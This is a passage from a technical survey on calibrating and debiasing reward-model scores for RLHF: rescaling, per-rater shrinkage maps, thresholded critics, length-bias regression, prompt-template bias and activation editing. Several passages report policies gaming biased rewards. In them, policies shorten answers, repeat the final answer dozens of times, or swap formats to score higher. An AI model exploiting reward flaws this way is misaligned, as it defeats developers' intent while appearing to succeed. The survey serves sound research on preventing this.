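Training maximises this quantity over 130,000 preference examples. A second version also labels responses "good", "normal" or "bad", and training pushes the ratings of good responses into the range 7 to 9 and those of bad ones into the range 1 to 3.

On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for the version with quality labels. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%. Rescaling a single model's scores could not have produced most of that gain.

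The calibration figures are less useful for choosing between rescaling and retraining. The baseline is a general language model that was not trained as a reward model, and the comparison includes no Bradley-Terry model and no baseline with a fitted temperature. Fitting a single temperature takes almost no work and might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also measured ECE on three quality tiers instead of on the margins between responses, so their figure of 5.2% is not comparable with an ECE for a rescaled reward model.

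### A separate map for each rater

People use the same rating scale differently. One person gives a decent answer 50 and another gives it 80, and some spread their ratings more widely than others. A single affine map can't account for these differences, so *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a separate map for each rater and pulls it towards the average map, a technique called empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The reward model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on PRISM preferences and then frozen.

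1. For each rater j with at least six ratings, ordinary least squares fits rating = α_j · r + β_j. The slope α_j is the number of rating points that this person gives for one unit of reward, and β_j is the person's baseline.
2. The method estimates how uncertain each slope is. Its sampling variance V_j is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings times the variance of the reward scores that the person rated.
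3. The fitted slopes differ partly because of this noise. The method takes their variance across raters and subtracts the average V_j. The remainder τ² estimates how much people really differ, and the method sets it to zero if it comes out negative.
4. The population slope α_pop is the average of the fitted slopes, with more weight on the more certain ones.
5. Each rater's final slope is ω_j · α_j + (1 − ω_j) · α_pop, where ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j). The baselines go through the same steps.

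Suppose the population slope is 8, one rater's fitted slope is 14, and τ² = 9. If the rater has given few ratings and V_j is 27, then ω_j is 0.25 and the final slope is 9.5. With nine times as many ratings, V_j falls to 3, ω_j rises to 0.75, and the final slope is 12.5.

Raj measured how well each map predicted held-out ratings from 1,394 people, using the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in rating points.

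| Map on PRISM | RMSE | Change from the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One shared affine map | 25.52 | |
| Separate maps, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate maps with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last gain is 7.59% to 9.42%. When Raj fitted the maps on each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the gain was 7.55%. On PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful something is, the gain was 9.66%. The improvement on PRISM is about two points on a 100-point scale, and the typical error is still 23 points.

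Most of this gain comes from the baselines. Shrunken baselines alone reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the baselines appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The baselines adjust for some people giving higher ratings than others, which would work just as well with a useless reward model. On PluriHarms, correcting only the baselines or only the slopes raised the error, but correcting both lowered it.

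Shrinkage matters most for people who have given few ratings. Without it, separate maps needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared map. Shrunken maps did better than the shared map from five ratings onwards but worse at around three, so Raj recommends the shared map until a person has given five. The method also raised the error for 28.1% of raters. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so if many of them belong to an underrepresented group, it also shrinks that group's real differences.

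Raj also gives a formula that uses a short pilot to predict the gain. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets with continuous ratings. On MultiPref, which records ordered categories of preference, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes that the rating scale is continuous and that people's slopes and baselines follow a bell curve. An error this large is a sign that the data do not fit those assumptions.

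Raj applied the method to HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings for several qualities, with one map per prompt instead of per rater. Predictions improved for four qualities, but there was no clear effect for verbosity, where the confidence interval included zero. Raj later trained the same kind of correction on other base models, with mixed results. Even if the method had clearly improved predictions of verbosity ratings, it would not have removed a bias towards long answers, because an affine map does not use length as an input.

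Lower rating error does not imply better ranking. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with both the shared map and the separate maps. One rater's final slope was slightly negative, which would have reversed the ranking predicted for that person, but this did not affect the measured accuracy. When all slopes are positive, every rater gets the same ranking of responses from the same reward model. If one person prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one, PEBS can learn how many points each generally gives to good answers, but it will predict the same favourite for both.

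Raj reports one result that does depend on comparing pairs of responses. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out preferences fell by 5.7%, although the median change was near zero and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. He attributes the gain to raters with unusual baselines. But a rater's baseline cancels when that rater compares two responses, so under the standard formula any change in this loss must come from the slopes.

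### Why scaling matters little in policy training

A map that improves stated probabilities may do nothing for a policy. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the scores appear only as exp(r / β), so dividing them by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. The same is true of the whole objective:

average of r / T − β · KL = (1 / T) · (average of r − Tβ · KL)

The factor 1 / T in front changes the size of the training steps but not which policy is best.

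With T = 3 and the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, developers could therefore leave the scores unchanged and raise β to 0.15. The margin of 0.18 between the long wrong sentence about Schrödinger's cat and the correct one would then multiply the odds between them by 3.3 instead of 37. That is a large change, but developers usually try several values of β, and those who do will reach the same set of policies with or without the calibration.

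Raj also ran PPO with a different reward model. The policy trained on uncorrected scores collapsed once its KL divergence from the reference reached 1.0, while the policy trained on PEBS scores remained stable. A slope below 1 acts like a larger β, so showing that the calibration itself helped would require a third run with uncorrected scores and a larger β. In another experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with PEBS scores and trained new DPO policies, which improved accuracy on pairs from unseen users by 8.81 and 12.90 percentage points. A positive affine map gives each rater's pairs the same labels as the raw scores do, so the natural control is relabelling with the raw scores.

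In some algorithms the scale has no effect at all. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and trains on each response's advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every reward becomes a·r + b with a positive a, then b disappears in the subtraction and a in the division:

(a·r_i + b − (a·mean + b)) / (a·std) = (r_i − mean) / std

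GRPO's normalisation gives rewards of 1, 2 and 6 the same advantages as rewards of 10, 20 and 60 (−0.93, −0.46 and 1.39). Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that this normalisation cancels even a scale deliberately chosen for each prompt. If GRPO adds its KL penalty as a separate term, the penalty's weight stays the same too, so rescaling the rewards by a fitted temperature has no effect.

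### Maps that bend the scale

A nonlinear map changes some margins more than others, so no choice of β can reproduce its effect, and normalising scores within a group does not cancel it. In 2024, Wang and co-authors (not the group behind MRMBench) proposed replacing the score r with log sigmoid(r − c), where c is a reference score for the prompt. This function rises almost one for one with r when r is well below c and flattens out when r is well above c.

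| Improvement in r − c | Gain in the transformed reward | Effect on the odds at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 0.970 | Multiplied by exp(19.4) |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.030 | Multiplied by 1.8 |

On the raw scores, both improvements would multiply the odds by exp(20). Training on the transformed reward puts strong pressure on the policy to fix bad responses and little on it to push good ones higher. Overoptimisation is also most likely at very high scores, since few training examples score that high.

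A curved map needs the reference score c to give all prompts a common zero point, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant f(x). This constant is harmless under a linear map. Under a curved one, if f(x) is large for some prompt, all the responses to it land on the flat part of the curve and the policy learns almost nothing from them, however bad they are.

Matrenok and colleagues rescale rewards using samples from the reference policy, a procedure they call reference calibration. Before training begins, the reference policy generates a fixed set of responses to every prompt, and the reward function scores them. During training, the procedure replaces each new response's reward r with its win rate, the share of reference responses that score no higher than r, and then applies a fixed function to the win rate.

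Applying an increasing function to the scores does not change a win rate, so neither the arbitrary constant nor a wrong scale matters, and there is no need to fit a temperature first. The reward also cannot exceed 1, the win rate of any response that beats all the reference samples, so the policy gains nothing by raising such a response's score further.

Matrenok and colleagues designed the curve for a different purpose. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, which they call sharpening. Their remedy is to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When rewards are simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, they prove that the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty is also the best policy for ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied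 by

k · (1 − p*)^(k−1)

where p* is the success rate of that best policy. Its value follows from the reference policy's success rate p_ref through the equation

k · (1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · log[ p*(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p*)) ]

With k = 4 and β = 0.5, solving this equation for a hard and an easy prompt gives the following.

| Reference success rate | Best policy, ordinary training | Best policy, pass@4 | Reward multiplier |
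|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% | 1.73 |
| 80% | 97% | 81% | 0.03 |

The multiplier differs between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt, so using it amounts to setting a separate β for each prompt. It moves almost all the pressure from the easy prompt to the hard one.

The researchers tested the method on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), training with k above 1 usually improved performance less than ordinary training when the model had one attempt, but more when it had many. The win-rate version showed the same pattern with Qwen on hard programming problems. On a validation set, the method used only one new response per prompt and matched an existing pass@k algorithm that needs at least k. The reference samples added at most 5% to training time.

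These rewards came from answer keys and test cases, however, which do not have the biases of a reward model. The results show that reshaping rewards per prompt changes what a policy learns, but the experiments did not test whether a win-rate reward also reduces overoptimisation of a learned reward model. If a reward model prefers long answers, the longest responses will also have the highest win rates.

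### Thresholding a frozen critic

The simplest nonlinear map is a threshold, which gives every response above a cut-off a reward of 1 and every other response 0. It is an isotonic map with a single step, and the ties it creates are intentional. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to a frozen critic, a network that estimates from a prompt and a partial response how likely the final answer is to be correct. A critic has the same structure as a reward model, but this one was trained on 563,200 mathematics solutions marked by an answer-checking program rather than on human preferences.

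Reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO) replaces the checking program with the critic during further PPO training. The critic's raw score v was unusable as a reward because, among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (correlation −0.43). In an early run, a policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 points.

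Li and colleagues fitted a correction on 512 responses with known outcomes. They divided the responses into ten groups by length and measured how far the average score in each group lay from the overall average, separately for correct and incorrect responses. The mean of the two deviations is the offset b for that length. Treating the two kinds of response separately preserves a real pattern in the data, that long answers are more often wrong. The reward is then

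1 if v − b(length) > τ, otherwise 0

They set τ to 0.5215 so that the share of responses with a reward of 1 matched the share that were correct, 53.5%. The resulting rule agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of the 512 responses.

To find out what the threshold contributes, they also trained policies on the continuous score v − b, with different amounts of length correction. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026 at one attempt. The starting policy scored 21.2%.

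| Reward | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no length correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Continuous, length correction up to 2,828 tokens | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Continuous, length correction up to 3,558 tokens | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Continuous, full length correction | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Threshold and length correction (mean of three runs) | Within 13% of the start | 25.7% | 21.2% |
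| Checking program (ordinary PPO) | Almost none | 25.0% | 21.7% |

The run that used the continuous score with full correction reached the highest accuracy of any run, but its accuracy then fell below its starting level. By step 250, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start, and nearly all responses reached the length limit. Normalising rewards within groups did not prevent the fall in accuracy. A run with group-relative advantages peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%.

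Once a response passes the threshold, a higher score does not increase the reward, so the policy gains nothing from any length bias left in the scores above it. The length correction is still necessary because the policy can use length to get a response past the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and no correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about four points.

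Li and colleagues conclude that RFPO matches PPO with the checking program. Averaged over four test sets, one RFPO policy scored 41.1% after 300 steps and the PPO policy scored 41.8%. But the starting policy scored 40.0%, so there was little room for the two to differ. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions problems, RFPO's score fell from 71.4% to 70.0%. The experiments trained one four-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics problems and without a KL penalty. They are better evidence that a threshold keeps training stable than that it improves a policy.

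Developers have to refit the cut-off for each model. Across nine checkpoints from the critic's training, the best cut-off on the raw score ranged from 0.462 to 1.082. A fixed cut-off also becomes too lenient as the policy changes. At the start of RFPO training, the share of responses that earned a reward exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point, but by step 300 the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic still ranked correct responses above incorrect ones about as well as before, so refitting the cut-off to recent responses could have corrected much of this drift. Using the checking program for a random half of the responses kept the gap to 1.3 points.

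## Subtracting the effect of length and other measurable attributes

A correction needs information besides the score to move a long, wrong answer below a short, correct one. The easiest information to obtain is a property that a program can count in the text, such as the number of characters. The correction estimates how much this property adds to the score and subtracts that amount. The best-known version needs no preference labels.

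### A fixed length penalty

The simplest correction charges every response the same amount per character:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · (number of characters in y)

Huang and colleagues use α = 0.001, a value from earlier work, so that 1,000 extra characters cost a response one point.

No single value of α suits all reward models, because their scores have different spreads. If a long answer scores 0.3 higher than a short one and has 500 more characters, a penalty of 0.5 for the extra length puts the short answer ahead by 0.2. Another model might rank responses identically but give scores ten times larger. The long answer would then lead by 3.0, and the same penalty would leave it ahead by 2.5.

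This happened with Eurus-RM-7b, one of eight reward models that Huang and colleagues used to rank language models. The penalty changed the agreement between its ranking and established rankings by at most 0.001. With internlm2-7b-reward, the penalty was too strong, and the rank correlation with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking fell from 0.893 to 0.718.

The right weight also depends on the data. In about 60% of RewardBench pairs, the two responses differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty moves the margin by less than 0.6. On AlpacaEval, fewer than 40% of pairs are that close in length. A weight that works on one dataset can therefore be too strong on the other. If a reward model already prefers short answers, a length penalty makes its bias worse.

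### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a curve that they estimate from the reward model's own scores. With q for the underlying quality and b(c) for the bias due to an attribute c, here the length in characters, the margin between two responses is

r1 − r2 = (q1 − q2) + (b(c1) − b(c2))

and the correction has to estimate the second bracket. If long answers are on average no better than short ones, any difference in average score between the two lengths must be bias.

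The simpler of their two methods, local averaging, uses this directly. Suppose a response of 1,500 characters scores 3.2 and one of 600 characters scores 2.9. Among all the scored responses, those close to 1,500 characters average 2.6 and those close to 600 average 1.9. The difference between these averages, 0.7, is the estimated effect of length. Subtracting it from the original margin of 0.3 gives −0.4, which favours the short response. "Close" means within a quarter of the average length difference between paired responses. If fewer than ten responses fall within that distance, the method does not change the pair's margin.

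A narrow window makes these averages noisy, while a wide one mixes responses of different lengths. Locally weighted regression depends less on the window's width. Huang and colleagues use a robust form of it called LOWESS.

1. For a response of length c, take the fraction f of all scored responses whose lengths are closest to c. Call the distance to the farthest of them D.
2. Give each of these responses the weight (1 − (distance / D)³)³. A response of exactly length c gets a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge gets 0.67, and one at the edge gets 0.
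3. Fit a straight line that predicts score from length, using these weights. The height of the line at c is the estimated bias for that length.
4. Measure how far every score lies from its estimate, and call the median of these distances s. Give each response a second weight, (1 − (distance / 6s)²)², or 0 if the distance exceeds 6s. Multiply the two weights and fit the lines again, so that a few extreme scores cannot bend the curve. Repeat this step three times.
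5. Subtract the estimated bias from each score.

A standard Python library does all this, and processing 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues set f to one third for large collections and to 0.9 for RewardBench, which has far fewer responses.

The method rests on three assumptions. Independence means that the true margin between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. Sufficient density means that the data contain enough responses near every length. Continuity means that responses of similar length have a similar bias. More data can satisfy the density assumption, and the continuity assumption is plausible for length. The method uses the independence assumption in place of preference labels, but this assumption is a claim about what people want, which the scores cannot confirm.

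### Gains on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues applied the corrections to 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, using the same settings for each. The table gives the change in benchmark score, in points. The last column gives the absolute rank correlation between score and length, averaged over the models.

| Correction | Mean gain | Largest gain | Largest loss | Correlation with length |
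|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 | 0.209 |
| Local averaging | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 | 0.039 |
| Regression | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 | 0.023 |
| Penalty, then regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 | 0.023 |

Regression lowered the scores of five models and the combination lowered the scores of four, in each case by about a point at most. Regression tended to reverse a larger share of pairs for models with a stronger length preference (rank correlation 0.84), so it largely leaves a model with little bias alone. The mean gain from regression varied only between 2.68 and 2.97 points for values of f between 0.1 and 1.0.

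There is little reason to apply the penalty before the regression. The regression fits straight lines, so it cancels any linear penalty subtracted beforehand. Under the published algorithm, the combination should give exactly the same corrected scores as the regression alone. The extra 0.18 points therefore probably come from a detail of the implementation.

A more important qualification is that Huang and colleagues fitted each curve to all 5,970 benchmark responses and then corrected those same responses. They used no labels, so the regression could not learn which answers were right. But a developer who scores new responses one at a time needs a curve fitted beforehand on other responses, which may differ in length and topic. Huang and colleagues also found that the regression still helped with much smaller samples, and they consider a few hundred responses enough. In that test, too, they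 corrected the responses they had used for the fit.

RewardBench also favours brevity. A rule that always picks the shorter response scores 60% on the whole benchmark and 90% on its Chat Hard section. A correction that shifts a model towards short answers will therefore raise its score, whether or not the model had a length bias. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the estimated bias by a constant γ before subtracting it. At γ = 1 the correlation between score and length is close to zero. The mean gain was highest, at 3.14 points, when γ was 1.4, which gives most models a mild preference for short answers. At that setting, the largest loss for any model grew to 3.08 points.

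The corrections were less reliable on the scores implicit in 46 DPO-trained policies. Regression gained about 1.6 points on average. Local averaging cut the accuracy of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 71.5% to 49.9%, roughly the level of random guessing. The fixed penalty had no effect on most of these models because their scores are so much larger than the penalty.

### Ranking language models

Developers also use reward models to compare language models. Huang and colleagues had eight reward models with a marked length bias each score the answers of 184 language models to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They converted the difference between each answer's score and the baseline answer's score into a Bradley-Terry probability, averaged these probabilities into a win rate for each language model, and ranked the language models by win rate.

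The table compares these rankings with established ones. Each figure is the rank correlation, averaged here over the eight reward models.

| Established ranking | No correction | Fixed penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Chatbot Arena, February 2024 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.895 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.921 |

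Regression improved the average agreement with every ranking, but by very different amounts. Against the August votes, which cover more language models than the February ones, the average gain was only 0.009, and agreement fell for two reward models, from 0.905 to 0.882 for internlm2-7b-reward and from 0.868 to 0.822 for BTRM-Qwen2. When the same votes were statistically adjusted to remove the effect of length, the gain was 0.068. Much of the August improvement thus appears only when the votes are also corrected for length. Either the voters share the reward models' bias toward longer answers, or they have good reasons to prefer some longer answers and the regression removes part of a real preference.

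However, the corrected rankings are harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues asked five language models to answer normally, briefly and at length, and measured how much each model's win rate varied between the three styles. Across the eight reward models, this variation was 21% to 38% before the correction and 9% to 12% after the regression.

### When longer answers really are better

Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1.0 higher than short ones on average. Of this, 0.6 reflects real quality, because the long answers tend to be more complete, and 0.4 is bias. The regression estimates only the total, so it subtracts 1.0 from the long answers, which is 0.6 too much.

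| True advantage of the long answer | Original margin | Margin after subtracting 1.0 | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Right, now a tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Right, now wrong |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Wrong, now right |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | Right both times |

The correction fixes the ranking of pairs in which bias had put a slightly better short answer below a long one, but it reverses the ranking of pairs in which the long answer was modestly better. Pairwise accuracy rises or falls depending on which kind of pair is more common in the test set. Setting γ to 0.4 would give the correct margin in all four rows. But if the bias were 1.0 and the answers did not differ in quality, the model would produce exactly the same scores by length, so the right γ cannot be determined from the scores alone.

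The critic that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics solutions is a real example. On 16,384 responses, the average score it gave fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for responses that reached the length limit. Accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend in scores reflected correctness. Subtracting the whole trend would have given the longest responses the same average score as the shortest, although they were right far less often. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating correct and incorrect responses separately, but their method requires an answer key.

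Where no answer key exists, preference labels can serve the same purpose. Developers can fit

p = sigmoid(a · (r1 − r2) − k · (c1 − c2))

to labelled pairs, where p is the probability that people prefer response 1. This is an ordinary logistic regression with two fitted numbers, so a few hundred labels can be enough. The corrected score is a·r − k·c. If people value the extra content in long answers, k covers only the part of the length effect that they do not value. In the example above, it would take 0.4 from the long answer. If the labellers themselves favour length for no good reason, k will come out too small.

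Independence can also fail because of what the prompts ask for. If every prompt ends with a request to be concise, shorter answers are better, and a correction that removes all correlation with length will score long answers too high relative to short ones.

### Prompts with different average scores

Pooling responses to different prompts in one regression can also bias the estimated effect of length. Training leaves an arbitrary constant f(x) added to the scores of all responses to a prompt x, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. If the prompts with long answers happen to have high constants, the regression will show a length effect that does not exist between responses to the same prompt.

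Suppose a reward model scores two poems written for one prompt at 1.0 (300 characters) and 0.9 (500 characters), and two essays written for another prompt at 3.0 (2,000 characters) and 2.9 (2,200 characters). In both pairs, the shorter answer scores 0.1 higher. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.23 for every 200 characters. Subtracting that line increases the shorter answer's lead from 0.1 to about 0.33, when the correction should have reduced it.

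Experiments suggest that regression can nearly remove the correlation between score and length across prompts while leaving a length preference among answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied the regression to sets of 64 candidate answers for each AlpacaEval prompt. Over all prompts together, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined the correlation within each prompt for five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the four most capable models preferred shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five preferred longer answers after the correction, and the same four had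 a stronger length preference than before.

The correction had mixed effects on the selected answers. It lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in two cases and raised it in two others. On GSM8K, it reduced the accuracy of one model's selected answers by 3.6 points.

Developers who have several responses to each prompt can avoid the problem by subtracting the prompt's average score and length from each response's score and length before fitting the curve, which removes the arbitrary constants. In the example, each prompt's shorter answer is 100 characters below the average length and 0.05 above the average score. The fitted line slopes slightly downwards, and subtracting it removes the small preference for short answers. The independence assumption can still fail, because better answers to the same prompt may be longer.

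### The re-test on RM-Bench

RM-Bench can show overcorrection that does not appear on RewardBench, because it separates pairs whose better response is more elaborate (Easy) from those whose better response is less elaborate (Hard). In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used RM-Bench to test the penalty and the regression as baselines for their own method, which edits individual neurons. They used FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM-gemma2-2B. Their scores for FsfairX without correction are slightly higher than those Liu and colleagues published.

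| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

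For FsfairX, regression raised Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 29, so the number of errors hardly changed. Hard accuracy went from 39 points below Easy accuracy to 20 points above it. After the correction, the model more often chose a wrong answer because it was plainer than the right one, which suggests that the regression replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a weaker preference for plain ones.

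With GRM, the two splits ended up within three points of each other, as they should after a successful correction, but overall accuracy rose by only about one point. Removing a length bias stops length from deciding close comparisons, but it does not help the reward model recognise the subtle errors that distinguish the answers in this benchmark.

Pooling prompts with different average scores is a more likely cause of FsfairX's overcorrection than real differences in quality, because RM-Bench pairs the versions of each answer in a way that makes length almost unrelated to correctness. Either way, a partial correction would probably have worked better. If the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks in proportion to γ, a value of about 0.65 would have closed it. The fixed penalty, a milder correction here, gave FsfairX its best overall score.

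On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues found that the same regression method raised the accuracy of the same reward model, FsfairX, from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where the better response was shorter, and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. GRM was already about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, and its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.7%.

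The two benchmarks probably give different results because their score margins differ in size. Many RewardBench pairs set a strong model's response against a weak model's, so a long, good answer leads by enough to stay ahead after losing its length bonus. In RM-Bench the errors are subtle, so the margin due to content is small and any change in the treatment of length reverses the ranking of many pairs. The RM-Bench result is probably the better guide for best-of-n and online training, where the policy samples several answers of similar quality to the same prompt.

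Shinoda and colleagues suspect that both length corrections penalise long answers more than necessary, and they report similar trade-offs in policies trained on the corrected labels. Developers who test a length correction should at least report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. If accuracy rises for one group and falls by the same amount for the other, the correction has only shifted errors between them.

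Even these separate figures don't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same benchmark results are compatible with a successful correction, an overcorrection, or a correction that pushes the policy towards some other bias. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the test data and the true reward fixed, and changes only the initial policy. It shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Developers therefore have to examine the answers that the corrected scores select, starting with a best-of-n run, which takes little compute.

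### Prompt-template bias

Besides length, a reward model can favour a whole format, such as a technical article over an advertisement. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. If the training data contain only articles for prompts that request articles, and only advertisements for prompts that request advertisements, the loss never compares the two formats. The reward model can then score all articles several points higher without increasing its training loss. Because its input combines the prompt and the response, it may attach this constant to the response's format instead of to the prompt.

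The constant then no longer cancels. During reinforcement learning, the policy may get a higher score by answering a request for an advertisement with an article. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15).

Their remedy adds a second linear output, which reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts the average score C of the responses to it. The training loss gains a term for the squared distance between each score and C:

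(r(x, y_preferred) − C)² + (r(x, y_rejected) − C)²

Policy training then uses r − C as the reward. In the example, the model trained this way gave the advertisement −4.19 and the article −5.76.

This is retraining, since the researchers updated all the weights of a Llama-2-7B reward model. The subtraction cannot have changed the order of the article and the advertisement. The second output depends only on the prompt, so C is the same for both and cancels out of the margin between them. The new order must come from the extra term in the loss, which changed the backbone. If developers fitted the same output to a frozen backbone and subtracted its prediction, best-of-n selections and DPO labels would not change.

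Retraining with this term also lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section from 89.7% to 74.0% and on Chat Hard from 41.9% to 34.4%, while Safety and Reasoning each rose by about three points. A version that also separates length from quality during training avoided most of these losses. At its middle setting, it scored 88.2% on Chat and 45.4% on Chat Hard.

For a frozen reward model, developers could treat format as the attribute c, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. They would collect prompts that request each format equally often and have a language model answer every prompt in every format. If using the wrong format lowers quality by about the same amount in every case, the formats have about the same true quality on average, so any differences in their average scores estimate the bias. Subtracting these differences can change the ranking of responses to the same prompt,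 because those responses now differ in c.

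## Editing the reward model's internal activations

A score is a single number, so it does not show how much of it came from a response's content and how much from its length or formatting. The regression correction subtracts the same amount from all responses of equal length, whether or not length influenced a particular score. The network's internal activations contain more information, and developers who can find the ones that represent formatting can remove its influence from each response's score separately. They can also target attributes that no program can count, such as a polite tone, if they can write pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute.

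The main difficulty is that the same activations often represent several features at once. If bold text and a clear explanation both raise the same group of activations, an edit that removes the model's sensitivity to one will damage its sensitivity to the other.

### Subtracting the mean difference

The simplest procedure starts with answers in two versions, one with Markdown and one in plain text. Developers run the reward model on both and average the difference in activations at each layer ℓ:

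d_ℓ = average of (h_ℓ(Markdown) − h_ℓ(plain))

They then subtract this vector whenever the model scores a response, so that the activations become h_ℓ − d_ℓ.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested this edit on six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. (They are a different group from the one that proposed order consistency.) The edit lowered the models' overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%, leaving five of the six close to random guessing.

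The models failed in different ways. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B went from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy pairs and from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard pairs, so its bias toward elaborate answers had become a stronger bias toward plain ones. QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scored between 46% and 50% on all three splits, so its rewards were almost unrelated to correctness.

Sun and colleagues blame the mixing of format and quality in the activations, and conclude that an edit must first separate the two. But the subtraction has a simpler flaw. Suppose a formatted answer has an activation of 3 along the format direction and a plain answer has 1, so that the mean difference is 2. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, and the gap between them is still 2. At the final layer, the edit would not change any margin at all:

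w · (h1 − d) − w · (h2 − d) = w · (h1 − h2)

In earlier layers, the subtraction affects margins only because the later layers are nonlinear, and it can push the activations for plain answers into a range that did not occur in training. Subtracting at several layers makes this worse because each Transformer layer adds its output to the activations it receives. The difference at layer 5 therefore already contains much of the difference at layer 4, and subtracting both removes the shared part twice.

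Projection avoids this flaw by removing each response's own component along the mean-difference direction, which turns the 3 and the 1 in the example into 0 and 0. *One Bias After Another* applies projection to the final layer, with a direction estimated from long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems (about 477 and 171 words on average). Across five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In an older model with a strong preference for long answers, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This experiment used a different attribute and benchmark from the SteerRM tests, but it shows that a mean difference can be a usable direction. The collapse in the SteerRM tests was therefore probably due in large part to how the researchers applied the edit.

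Projection can still remove too much. The same researchers added the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and the correctness of the answer. They then removed the directions associated with these levels, scaling the removed component by a strength α, where α = 1 removes the whole component. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For an AllenAI reward model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1, because removing the whole component took out information about correctness that this model was using.

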